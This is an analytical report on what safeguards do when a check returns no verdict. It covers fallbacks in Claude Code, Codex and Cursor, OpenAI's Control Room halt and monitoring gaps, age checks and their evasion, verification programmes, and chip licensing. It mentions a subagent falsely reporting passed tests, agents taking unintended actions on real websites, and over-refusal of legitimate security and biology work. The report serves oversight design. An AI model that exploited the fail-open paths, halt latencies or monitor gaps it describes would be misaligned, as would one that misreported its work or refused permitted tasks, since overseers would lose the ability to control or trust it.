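Each step has exceptions. For example, an "allow" rule doesn't exempt changes to Claude Code's own settings from review.

This order limits the damage when the classifier is down. The agent can still read the project, edit its files and run commands that the user's rules allow, so it has a degraded mode without anyone having designed one. What Claude Code does beyond that depends on what is missing:

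| What is missing | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| A verdict on one action | Denies the action |
| Server review for the whole session | Uses its own classifier |
| Auto mode, when the session starts | Starts with human approval |
| The user's answer to a prompt about deleting a critical folder, in auto mode | Denies the deletion after two minutes |
| The review of a subagent's finished work | Delivers the report with a note |
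| The sandbox | Shows a warning and runs commands without it |

A server often reviews an action in the same request in which the model proposes it. Claude Code denies the action if the response ends before the review arrives, if it can't read the review, or if the server's check times out. Failing closed is reasonable here because a shell command can do almost anything the user can, while a refused command usually only has to be retried. If the check failed open, attackers could also get actions through without review by planting text that slows it down.

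The drawback of failing closed is that an outage stops most of the agent's useful work. Some failures also last until somebody repairs them. On Amazon Bedrock, for instance, the check can fail every time if the customer's account has no access to the classifier's model. Failing closed at least makes this fault obvious on the first day.

Some connections never return a server review for the session, often because a company's proxy, a program that relays its traffic, strips it out. Denying every unreviewed action would make auto mode useless on those connections, so Claude Code sends the actions to its own classifier instead.

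The value of a backup reviewer depends on how independent it is of the agent. Claude Code's classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5. If that model is unavailable, the classifier uses the session's own model, or an Opus model if the session runs a Fable model. The reviewer may then be a copy of the agent that proposed the action. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that copies of one model tend to fail on the same tasks, so such a reviewer could share the agent's mistakes.

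If Claude Code's auto mode isn't available when a session starts, perhaps because Anthropic has temporarily turned it off, the session starts in Manual mode and the user has to approve most commands. The user knows the task and has the authority to decide, but users approve almost every prompt, so this fallback provides less protection than it seems to. An automated run has no user to approve actions, so Claude Code denies any action that needs permission unless a rule or another program approves it.

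**Repeated denials.** When an agent reaches either of the two limits on blocked actions described earlier, the manual prompts return. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's systems. The user can supply that context, so returning control to them makes sense when the classifier is running but making wrong decisions.

Asking the user to decide makes less sense during an outage, because it replaces the classifier with a person who catches far fewer dangerous commands. Claude Code partly avoids this. If a separate safety check blocks the classifier's own request, the resulting denial doesn't count toward the two limits. If the server returns no verdict ten times in a row, Claude Code can end the agent's turn. This gives control back to the user, as a prompt would, but without asking them to approve a risky command.

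A check can also go uncompleted because a person doesn't respond. When an agent in Claude Code's auto mode tries to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home folder, Claude Code shows a prompt in the terminal with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, Claude Code denies the deletion and the agent continues with other work. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further deletions of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message. A user who comes back late loses little because they can still run the command themselves.

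### Missing facts inside a working check

A classifier can be running normally and still lack a fact it needs. Claude Code's rules handle two such cases differently. The classifier blocks a command that would delete everything in a folder if the folder's name is stored in a variable whose value it can't determine. It doesn't block the agent from pushing code to a repository solely because it can't determine whether the repository is public, but its other rules still apply.

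The difference is defensible. The agent can get past the first block in seconds by writing out the folder's name, and the deletion might be irreversible. Blocking every push to a repository of unknown status could interrupt a lot of ordinary work. But a mistaken push can also be irreversible, so a company with confidential code may want to list its trusted repositories, which leaves the classifier with fewer repositories of unknown status.

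A check can also finish without information it needs. If a user tells Claude "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes for as long as it can read that message in the conversation. Claude Code *compacts* long conversations by shortening the older parts to save space, and the message may disappear. The classifier would then return "allow" on time, and no log would show a missing verdict. Anthropic recommends a written "deny" rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

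### Where Claude Code continues without the safeguard

An agent can give part of a task to a *subagent*, a second agent that works separately and reports back. The classifier reviews the task before the subagent starts, the subagent's actions as it works, and the completed work and report at the end. If the final review finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the report, with a security warning at the top. If the classifier is unavailable for the final review, Claude Code adds a note to verify the work before acting on it.

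If the review of a subagent's report can't be completed, withholding the report wouldn't undo anything the subagent had done, and the user would lose the work. Earlier reviews have also covered the riskiest actions. Claude Code delivers a report even when the review finds a problem, so it would be odd to withhold one because the review was missing.

However, the main agent is a language model and might not follow the note. A report can be misleading even if no dangerous command ran. For example, the subagent may claim that all tests passed when it never ran them. The main agent may then edit files based on that claim, and the classifier doesn't review ordinary edits in the working folder. A finished report rarely goes out of date within a minute, so Claude Code could retry the review for a minute before delivering the report with a note.

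The sandbox has a more permissive default. According to the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. This happens on unsupported systems, or on Linux when a required program is missing. Ubuntu Linux 24.04 and later have security settings that stop the sandbox from working until the user adds an exception.

Anthropic doesn't give a reason for this default, but refusing to run any commands would make the agent nearly useless on those machines, and many users would probably turn the sandbox off. The commands should also still go through the usual permission check, so users in Manual mode see more prompts. If the agent is in the mode that skips permission checks, almost no safeguards remain, which is why Anthropic says to use it only on isolated machines.

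The argument for failing open during a short outage doesn't apply well here. A filter outage affects everybody for a few minutes, whereas a missing program leaves the same machine unprotected in every session until somebody installs it. The warning also reappears each session, and users who see it every day are likely to stop reading it.

Companies can set "sandbox.failIfUnavailable" to "true", which turns the warning into a hard failure. Anthropic intends this for organisations that require the sandbox as a security measure. It would also suit machines where an agent runs unattended, since nobody is there to read a warning. The setting applies only when the sandbox can't start. If a working sandbox blocks a command, Claude may ask to run that command outside it, and a separate setting, "allowUnsandboxedCommands", controls whether that is possible.

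### Codex's timeouts and Cursor's allowlist

In OpenAI's Codex, the automatic reviewer described earlier reviews only actions that cross the sandbox's boundary, such as changing a file outside the permitted folders. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains what happens when the reviewer denies an action or takes too long.

Codex reports a reviewer timeout separately from a denial. After a denial, it tells the agent not to pursue the same result another way, and to find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. After a timeout, it tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

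The distinction is useful because retrying the same request makes sense after a timeout but not after a denial. An agent that mistook a timeout for a denial might abandon a safe, direct method for a complicated one, or tell the user that company policy forbids something it permits. But an agent eager to finish could take "not proof that the action is unsafe" as encouragement. A better message would add that the timeout doesn't prove the action is safe either.

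OpenAI doesn't state outright whether the action runs after a timeout. The design suggests that it doesn't, since the reviewer only replaces an approval that the action needs to leave the sandbox. A company that depends on the action being blocked should make the reviewer time out and check whether the action runs.

Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Unlike Claude Code, it doesn't switch to a series of prompts. The user can approve one denied action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too. This prevents a hurried user from overruling the reviewer on the worst actions. It also means the override probably fails whenever the reviewer is down, so the user would have to return to manual approval.

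If its sandbox can't start, Cursor, another AI coding tool, falls back to an allowlist of commands that can run without approval. In early 2026, users on its forum reported the message *Sandbox is unavailable. Falling back to allowlist mode for this session*. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, said that command approval should still work, but without the sandbox's full isolation.

An allowlist only partly replaces a sandbox, because it controls which commands start but not what they can access. If a developer has allowed the command that runs a project's tests, anything in the test scripts will run with the developer's own access when there is no sandbox. Developers may also have made the list too broad because they expected the sandbox to limit the damage from mistakes. A separate, shorter list for sessions without a sandbox would fix this second problem.

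One user in the thread found that the message disappeared after a restart, but wasn't sure that the sandbox had come back. To check, the user asked the agent to create a small file outside the project folder, chose to run the command in the sandbox, and was surprised when it succeeded. It isn't clear from this one report whether the sandbox was off or had looser limits than the user expected. But trying a harmless action that the sandbox should block at the start of each session is a better test than looking for a warning.

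### When stopping does harm

Blocking an action is safe only if the situation stays acceptable without that action. If a permission check fails, blocking the next action could leave a robot gripping someone's arm or a program halfway through a change.

*AuthGuard-R*, described earlier, allows a robot only a short list of emergency actions when its permission check fails. The paper also warns against letting the robot's controller carry out the language model's raw command just because the checking program has crashed.

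The emergency list needs precise conditions because an attacker could try to trigger it. In an early *AuthGuard-R* test, the robot was supposed to return to base only when a trusted sensor showed a low battery, but the written policy left out that condition, so the gate accepted an unauthorised return. With the condition added, the gate rejected the same action. The later tests covered unauthorised actions, all of which the gate blocked. They did not evaluate the emergency list, so its value remains unproven.

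An emergency action must not depend on whatever has failed. If a robot has lost its network connection, it needs emergency rules stored on board. If it can no longer determine its location, returning to a safe position could be more dangerous than stopping.

Software agents face the same difficulty with a database migration, a change to how a database stores information. Suppose an agent moves customers' addresses from an old table to a new one with 20 commands, each of which needs a verdict. If 0.1% of checks return no verdict and the safeguard fails closed, about 2% of migrations (1 − 0.999²⁰) stop before the end. Stopping before the first command does no harm, but stopping after the tenth may leave half the addresses in each table while the company's website reads only one. The safeguard would then also block the commands that could put the addresses back.

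The company can prevent this in several ways:

- Run the migration as a *transaction*, a group of changes that the database either completes in full or undoes. This is the simplest remedy, but it may not be practical for very large changes or those that involve several systems.
- Copy first and delete last. The website keeps using the old table until the new one is complete, so the agent can stop at any point.
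- Get one verdict on the whole plan before starting, including the commands that would reverse it. The approval should cover only those commands and expire soon afterwards.

Claude Code's classifier blocks migrations of live systems by default. A user can lift the block by naming the specific action, so a person normally decides before the migration starts. But that approval usually covers a single action. If the migration takes several commands, the agent could get stuck partway through unless the user gives a standing approval covering them all.

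Restarting after a pause can be as risky as stopping. In an outage report, OpenAI describes a protective mechanism that paused part of the scheduling that assigns computing capacity to its models. Other programs kept queuing changes based on information that was going out of date. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took several of the engines that run the models out of service, disrupting the service for about 30 minutes. An agent whose actions are queued while its permission check is down could cause similar trouble. When the check recovers, the agent should look at the current state again and request new verdicts, because a deletion that was correct an hour ago may now remove something people are using.

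### Defaults for one coding agent

Suppose a company's coding agent loses its permission check while its sandbox, which has no internet access, keeps working. Reasonable defaults would be:

| Action without a verdict | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read or edit project files | Allow | The company keeps earlier versions, and the contents can't leave the sandbox |
| Run tests in the sandbox | Allow | The sandbox limits what they can reach |
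| Install a new software package | Hold | The package may contain harmful code, and waiting costs little |
| Send data outside the company | Hold | Nobody can recall the data |
| Delete data that has no backup | Block | Nobody can restore the data |
| Finish or reverse a migration already under way | Follow the plan approved at the start | Stopping halfway may do more harm |

The default in the second row applies only while the sandbox is working. If the sandbox also fails, the tests should wait, because a test script can run any code. A single setting for "permission check unavailable" can't cover both cases, so the agent's software has to check which of its other safeguards are working.

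For an agent that pays invoices, holding most actions would be the better default, since delaying a payment by an hour rarely causes a problem. An agent that manages a hospital's ventilation would need a list of emergency actions similar to the robot's.

### How AI developers halt their own models

OpenAI has built a central stop for the models in its research systems. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that it connects every research job in which a model produces output, including training and evaluation, and halts output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the mechanism:

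1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can raise an alarm or pause the job directly, depending on the risk.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identifier to Control Room, which marks it as terminated.
3. The next time the job asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request.

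The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because a cache keeps earlier permissions valid for a short time. OpenAI wants to make the halt immediate. Until then, an agent that runs a command every five seconds could run seven more after the decision to halt it. Including the 50 seconds that the monitor in the first example took on average to raise the alarm, it could run about 17 in total. Refusing further output also wouldn't necessarily end a program that the agent had already started.

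Control Room fails closed. According to 凤凰网, if it breaks down or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, OpenAI's systems refuse the requests that depend on it until it recovers. A single fault could therefore stop all of OpenAI's frontier research. But the disruption would mainly affect OpenAI, and a training job can usually resume from a saved copy. An agent that tried to disable Control Room would also cut off its own output.

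OpenAI's public products use a more centralised system, which the company says already has ways to take a model out of service. The trade-off is different there because a stop mechanism that failed closed could cut off every customer during a fault.

Control Room can stop only what people or monitors notice. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several layers of monitoring, from probes of a model's internal activity to automated investigations and human responders. METR, an independent evaluation group, reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents had gaps that July.

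A developer can reduce its dependence on monitors by removing a capability altogether. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safeguards that include sandboxing models during research. 日本時事新聞's report on it, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that models train without an internet connection and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

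Anthropic took a similar step in October 2026, when it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

An agent that browses copies of websites, with no connection to the real ones, can't send a form to a real office even if a checking program times out or crashes. But testing on copies is less realistic, so the developer learns less about how the agent behaves when websites change, respond slowly or contain text that nobody at the company wrote. Anthropic could restore some of that realism by allowing access to a few websites whose owners have agreed to take part, with a permission check that fails closed for any other address.

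## Choosing the default for age, identity and software licence checks

A check on a user's age or identity can stay unfinished for months, whereas a permission check on an agent's command usually finishes within seconds. The missing fact is about the user, not the message, so retrying the check won't supply it. The default therefore becomes the normal service for everyone who hasn't been verified.

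The designer has to compare the losses to each person over the time a mistake lasts. If a content filter fails closed for an hour, each user loses an hour of use. But if a chatbot mistakes an adult for a child, the adult may get restricted answers every day until the mistake is corrected, and a child mistaken for an adult goes without protection for just as long.

### How ChatGPT treats users of uncertain age

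Before it had finished its age check, OpenAI announced in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that ChatGPT would default to the under-18 experience whenever it was not confident about a person's age or had incomplete information. Adults would be able to prove their age. OpenAI explained that it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflict.

ChatGPT's age prediction system began rolling out on consumer plans on 20 January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model uses how long an account has existed, the times of day it is active, its usage over time and the user's stated age to estimate whether it belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists general conversation topics among the signals, and says that the estimate can override the date of birth given at sign-up.

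Since August 2026, OpenAI has put these accounts into a separate version of the chatbot, described in its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). This version is a degraded mode that fails closed only for the riskier content. It limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay and content that promotes unhealthy dieting, but still helps with schoolwork and ordinary questions. Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of youth and families called it the "default experience" for anyone OpenAI predicts is under 18.

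OpenAI's default covers two situations. A new account has so little history that the check is close to returning no verdict, but waiting will help. When an old account has mixed signals, the check has been completed with low confidence, and more time may not improve the result. The blog Educated Guesswork distinguishes random errors in age checks from deterministic ones. A teacher who asks about homework every evening might look like a teenager each time the model runs, so repeating the estimate wouldn't correct the mistake.

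Age estimates can also change, so an adult who has used the full version for months can be moved into the teen version. They then get an email and a prompt to verify their age. Once a user has verified, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. This protects adults from repeated mistakes, but if a parent verifies and then shares the account with a child, the child is not checked.

### What a small error rate does at this scale

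None of these OpenAI announcements includes an error rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million under-18 users a week, that would be about 12 million people. The figure predates the teen version, and OpenAI may have improved the system since.

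The only evidence of the opposite mistake, treating adults as teenagers, comes from complaints. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode, including long-standing subscribers to the expensive Pro plan, but gives no count.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users under 18 and 500 million adults, and its designer can choose between two thresholds. The rates below are invented, apart from the 12%:

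| Mistake | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Minors treated as adults | 12%, or 12 million | 5%, or 5 million |
| Adults treated as minors | 2%, or 10 million | 6%, or 30 million |

The lenient threshold classifies 98% of adults correctly but still places 10 million adults in the teen version, where they make up about a tenth of users. The strict threshold protects 7 million more minors but restricts 20 million more adults, so it is worthwhile only if placing a minor in the adult version does at least about three times as much harm as placing an adult in the teen version.

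Age verification reduces the harm of restricting adults by mistake, because an adult can verify once to end the restriction. Suppose the teen version does an adult $1 of harm a month, the adult version does a minor $9 of harm a month, and people keep their accounts for two years. Without verification, the total harm is $24 for each adult given the teen version and $216 for each minor given the adult version. Under the basic rule from the section on expected losses, the default would then be to restrict any account with more than a 10% chance of belonging to a minor. If every restricted adult verified, losing $5 worth of time and privacy, the threshold would fall to about 2%. If a fifth of adults couldn't or wouldn't verify, it would be about 4%.

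The calculation assumes that the teen version prevents all the harm. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports tests by Common Sense Media, which rates media for families. Testers posing as teenagers used accounts linked to a parent to discuss self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour, and the parent received no alert, though some other protections worked. If the teen version prevented only half the harm, the 4% threshold would rise to between 7% and 8%. Improving the teen version can therefore justify a strict default as much as improving the age estimate does.

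### The price of proving one's age

An adult can leave the teen version by verifying their age with Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate.

Some users still object, and one quoted by TechRadar would rather cancel a subscription than send a selfie. The worry has some basis. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside support company may have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, some of whom had sent them in to appeal a decision about their age. Deleting images quickly reduces the number a breach could expose, but some would still be at risk. If 10 million adults verified at an even rate over a year, a seven-day limit would leave about 190,000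 people's images in storage at any moment.

The way out of the teen version has also become less certain. In January, OpenAI promised that misplaced users would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. By November, its help page said that availability varied by account. Adults can verify at any time if a new estimate has moved them out of the full version, but others have to check whether their account is eligible, and some phones were showing the option to people who couldn't use it. An adult whose account started in the teen version may therefore have no way to leave it until the estimate changes, so the default may not be temporary for them.

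### Access programmes for security and biology work

A security researcher and a criminal can both ask for code that exploits the same software flaw. A filter that reads only the message can't tell them apart, so AI developers have started checking the customer as well. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

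OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is its counterpart for Claude. Approved customers get fewer refusals on security work, and everyone else keeps the standard safeguards. The terms in autumn 2026 were:

| Access level | Who can apply | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but generally not on the newest ones |
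| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and access to specialised ones |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | ID check; decision in about two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Up to 75 users; target of two weeks, but reviews were taking longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Up to 25 users; review with the US government, no target date |

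Both companies keep a strict default even after approval. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off until an administrator enables it and the user turns it on for a request. Anthropic gives qualified applicants the lower level while it reviews the rest of their application for a higher one, which is a sensible way to offer reduced access during a slow check.

An independent researcher still can't prove their trustworthiness as fully as a company can. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red, and without it OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards. This may be reasonable, since a company can supervise its staff and lose its access if they misbehave. But a missing verdict then often reflects the applicant's circumstances rather than their intent.

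Verification also raises the share of malicious requests among unverified users if honest users are more likely than attackers to get verified. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 sensitive requests are malicious. If the honest users who send 80% of the legitimate requests get verified and no attacker does, the unverified group sends 198 legitimate requests and the same 10 malicious ones, so the malicious share rises from 1% to about 5%. This makes a strict default for unverified users easier to defend, but the honest people among them face more suspicion than before.

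Anthropic at first applied such a default to nearly everyone who asked its Fable 5 model about biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model launched with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model, which by August was Opus 5. Anthropic knew this would block many harmless questions, but the alternative was to delay the whole model's release by weeks or months.

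An August update reduced these switches by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, mostly by letting through everyday health and educational questions. That figure doesn't measure how many of the remaining switches involved legitimate work, so it isn't a false-refusal rate. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional drug research. Anthropic has since introduced a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive safeguards on other Claude models.

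OpenAI offers vetted organisations fewer restrictions on its main models and access to a separate biology model, GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says eligible organisations worldwide have been able to get GPT-Rosalind since September. A subscription alone doesn't provide access, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, although academic labs at US universities have their own route. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims.

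### Researchers whom the checks restricted wrongly

Security researchers complained repeatedly about AI safeguards in 2026. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude Code was blocking them partway through their work. If the classifier had flagged something earlier in a conversation, it could reject even a simple follow-up, and the researcher had to start again. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, the security specialist Matt Suiche said that asking Fable to write secure code was enough to move a user to a weaker model.

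OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, drew similar reports. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) refers to dozens of false alarms on the project's public issue tracker. Codex sent a flagged request to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. After repeated flags, it could send all of an account's requests there until the user was verified or the restriction expired. None of these reports gives the total number of requests, so they can't show how often the checks are wrong. Anthropic warns that even approved customers may have permitted work blocked.

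The verification system can fail too. OpenAI corrected a technical fault in its process for Daybreak Blue, removed access from the people affected and asked them to reapply, without guaranteeing approval. It apologised and said the error was its own. A grace period would have spared honest researchers the interruption. But OpenAI doesn't say what went wrong, and if the fault had approved people who didn't qualify, a grace period would also have let them keep the extra access.

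When identity information is missing, a restriction can affect people who did nothing suspicious. If OpenAI detects suspicious security activity in the traffic of a company that doesn't attach a separate identifier to each user, it may temporarily cut off the whole company from the models concerned. If the company has already supplied identifiers, OpenAI can suspend only the user involved, after a human review and warnings.

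### Evasion of the UK's age checks

On 25 July 2025, the UK began requiring websites with pornography, and platforms with certain other content harmful to children, to use "highly effective" age checks. They must keep unverified visitors away from that content, so the law in effect makes them fail closed. Users can get around the check with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through another country so that they appear to be visiting from abroad.

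VPN use rose at once. Proton VPN reported that hourly sign-ups from the UK had jumped by more than 1,400%, but that figure covers only one provider's new customers when interest was highest. Ofcom, the regulator, published better data for the whole country. Daily users of VPN apps rose from about 650,000 before the deadline to a peak of more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to about 900,000 by November, reversing two-thirds of the increase.

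These numbers don't measure how many children got past the checks. A VPN app doesn't record why somebody opened it, and many of the new users were probably adults who didn't want to hand over a face scan or an ID. Children could also borrow an adult's account, use a VPN that the count missed or move to a site that didn't comply with the law. The later fall is equally hard to interpret, because people may have accepted the checks, lost interest or found a site without them.

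Traffic to the regulated sites also doesn't show how many people the check stopped. Pornhub's owner said in October 2025 that visits from the UK had fallen by 77%, but that fall includes people who avoided the check by hiding their location with a VPN or moving to a non-compliant site.

Users also tried to fool the check itself. Soon after the deadline, journalists and players reported passing Discord's face scan by showing it a video game character. When this works, the check returns "adult", so the default for unverified users never applies.

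The UK evidence only partly applies to ChatGPT. A VPN helps people avoid a rule that applies in one country, but OpenAI estimates age from the account's behaviour and has been applying the teen version worldwide. A teenager would more likely borrow a parent's account or switch to another chatbot. As with the workarounds described earlier, OpenAI would see little of either in its own records.

### Licence servers and the 2007 Windows failure

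Software companies have dealt with unverified customers for decades. A licensed program contacts a server from time to time to confirm that the customer has paid. Many licences include a grace period so that a broken connection does not lock out paying customers.

Microsoft's Key Management Service, which organisations run to activate Windows on their own networks, has a long grace period. An activation lasts 180 days, and each computer tries to renew it every seven days. A computer that has been renewing on schedule can therefore lose contact with its server for more than five months before its activation expires, and Windows then mainly displays reminders. A long grace period suits a check meant to collect payment, because an unpaid copy costs Microsoft some revenue that it may still recover, while a locked computer can halt work at a hospital or factory.

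A grace period helps only when the licence server does not respond, not when it returns a wrong result. On 24 August 2007, Microsoft accidentally put unfinished code on the servers for Windows Genuine Advantage, its programme for detecting counterfeit copies of Windows. For about 19 hours, the servers identified some paying customers' copies as not genuine. Affected computers running Windows Vista lost features such as transparent windows. Microsoft said that fewer than 12,000 systems were affected.

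Microsoft had designed its licence check to fail open, and said afterwards that every copy would have passed if the servers had been down. But the servers were running and returned the wrong result, so the default never applied.

One remedy is to extend the grace period to copies that suddenly start failing. If a copy of Windows has passed every check for a year and then fails one, the program can warn the customer and check again over several days before disabling anything. The servers should also stop enforcing "not genuine" verdicts if these rise sharply across all customers, because so many counterfeits are unlikely to appear at once.

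A grace period is harder to justify for age checks. When a new estimate moves an adult into ChatGPT's teen version, ChatGPT applies the protections and asks for proof of age at the same time. A week's grace would let adults verify before losing anything, but it would also leave minors in the adult version for a week. With the invented monthly losses used earlier, $1 for an adult and $9 for a minor, the grace period would be worthwhile only if more than nine in ten of the newly moved accounts belonged to adults.

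## Choosing the default for licences and location checks in AI chips

The US government restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, but chips can be resold or stolen after they leave the country. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed two kinds of check that would continue after the sale. A licence check stops the chip unless an authority has recently approved its use. A location check tries to confirm that the chip is still in an approved place and reports any problem, but the chip keeps running. If no answer arrives, the licence check fails closed, while the location check leaves people to decide what to do.

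### How an offline licence works

With offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds an unexpired or unused signed licence, but it doesn't need a constant network connection. Aarne, Fist and Withers set out the general idea in a report for the think tank CNAS, as did Kulp and colleagues in a report for RAND. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a specific design that a manufacturer could install by updating a chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it.

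Each licence is a small file with an allowance of clock cycles, the identity of one chip and a licence number. A regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key:

1. When the chip starts, it confirms that the manufacturer signed its firmware.
2. It looks in its memory for a licence that names this chip, has a higher number than any it has used before, grants a sensible allowance and carries a valid signature.
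3. If it finds one, it records the number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs.
5. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it has none, it asks for one and refuses to compute until one arrives.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, or just under seven days of continuous use at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The owner can request licences through a website or by email, so the scheme also works in a data centre with no internet connection.

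A chip that needs regular licence renewals has to fail closed. A regulator stops the chip by not issuing its next licence, so the chip can't distinguish a refusal from a lost connection. If it kept working without a new licence, a smuggler could keep using it by leaving it disconnected. Short-lived website certificates rely on expiry for the same reason.

### Security features and weaknesses of the firmware design

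Petrie lists the hardware features that the scheme needs to resist attack:

| Feature | What it prevents | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification and rollback protection | Altered firmware, or an older version without the licence check | High |
| Protected permanent memory | Using a licence twice, or on many chips | High, unless the chip requests a new licence at every start |
| Signed reports of firmware version and licence use | Staying on insecure firmware, or hoarding licences | Medium |
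| Several usage meters | Tampering with a single meter | Medium |
| Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing | Unnoticed physical attacks | Medium |

Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has the features rated high, but it is unclear how much spare protected memory it has. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence uses up one bit, 100 bits would last less than two years with weekly licences and about eight years with 30-day ones. Scarce memory therefore favours longer licences, but these also give smugglers more time to use a chip.

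A single flawed firmware release could also unlock many chips, because an attacker can install any signed version that the rollback protection still accepts. Nvidia made a similar mistake in 2021, when it released a driver that removed the company's limit on cryptocurrency mining from one of its graphics cards.

Physical attacks are the main weakness that better firmware can't fix. Petrie argues that these attacks may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That gives some protection against smugglers with large numbers of chips, but less against a government with a good laboratory.

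Owners could also save up licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. But spare licences also let an honest owner's chips keep running when the issuer is down, so a regulator that eliminates stockpiles also removes this grace period.

### Off-switches built into the chip

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes a design that is harder to attack physically. The manufacturer would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block controls an essential operation, such as adding numbers or passing data along, and stops that operation when the block's own allowance runs out. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

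Each block generates a random number and sends it to the authority, usually through the chip's owner. The authority signs a licence for that number, and the block accepts only that licence. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use around 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

The same redundancy makes it more likely that a chip will stop legitimate use by accident. If each block has a one-in-a-million chance of a fault that stops its operation, and the chip can't work around it, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one such fault (1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Petrie acknowledges that flaws could prevent legitimate use but expects the usual chip-testing methods to control the risk.

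Restarting is a larger problem. A block's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, and in the main version of the design the owner can't get a licence in advance because the block hasn't yet generated its random number. If a data centre loses power while the issuer is unreachable, all of its chips stay off, even if they received licences the day before. In the firmware design, a chip also loses the rest of its current licence at power-off, but it can store another.

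*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, by Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, proposes a system that would control what an AI chip computes as well as whether it runs. A secure processor beside the chip would check its work against agreed rules, and a protective enclosure would guard both against tampering. In principle, the system could stop an unapproved training run while letting a hospital's software continue. It would also have more to check, so there would be more ways for a check to be left incomplete.

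By late 2026, parts of these systems existed, but not the whole:

| Mechanism | Status |
|---|---|
| Firmware verification and rollback protection | In chips on sale |
| Licences that unlock extra processor features | Used commercially by Intel |
| Software that shows where a company's AI chips are | In use at Nvidia |
| Firmware licences for AI chips | Published design |
| Embedded off-switches | Published design |
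| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Proposal |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review published in April 2026, describes enforcement built into hardware as "largely theoretical". In 2024, Petrie estimated that a firmware version could be ready within a year, but this covered only the engineering work, which no manufacturer was obliged to do.

### How long a licence should last

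Suppose licences last 30 days, owners renew them at expiry, and the expiry dates fall evenly across the month. If the issuer goes down for three days, the 10% of chips due for renewal in that time stop. When the authority decides to stop renewing a diverted chip's licence, the licence has from 0 to 30 days left, so the chip runs for 15 more days on average.

If owners instead renew seven days early, every chip has at least seven days left when the outage begins, so none stops. But if each new licence lasts 30 days from its date of issue, a diverted chip now has between 7 and 30 days left, or 18.5 on average.

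More generally, if a licence lasts *L* days and the owner renews it *m* days before it expires, an outage of *d* days, where *d* is between *m* and *L*, stops a fraction (*d* − *m*)/(*L* − *m*) of chips. A diverted chip runs for another (*L* + *m*)/2 days on average.

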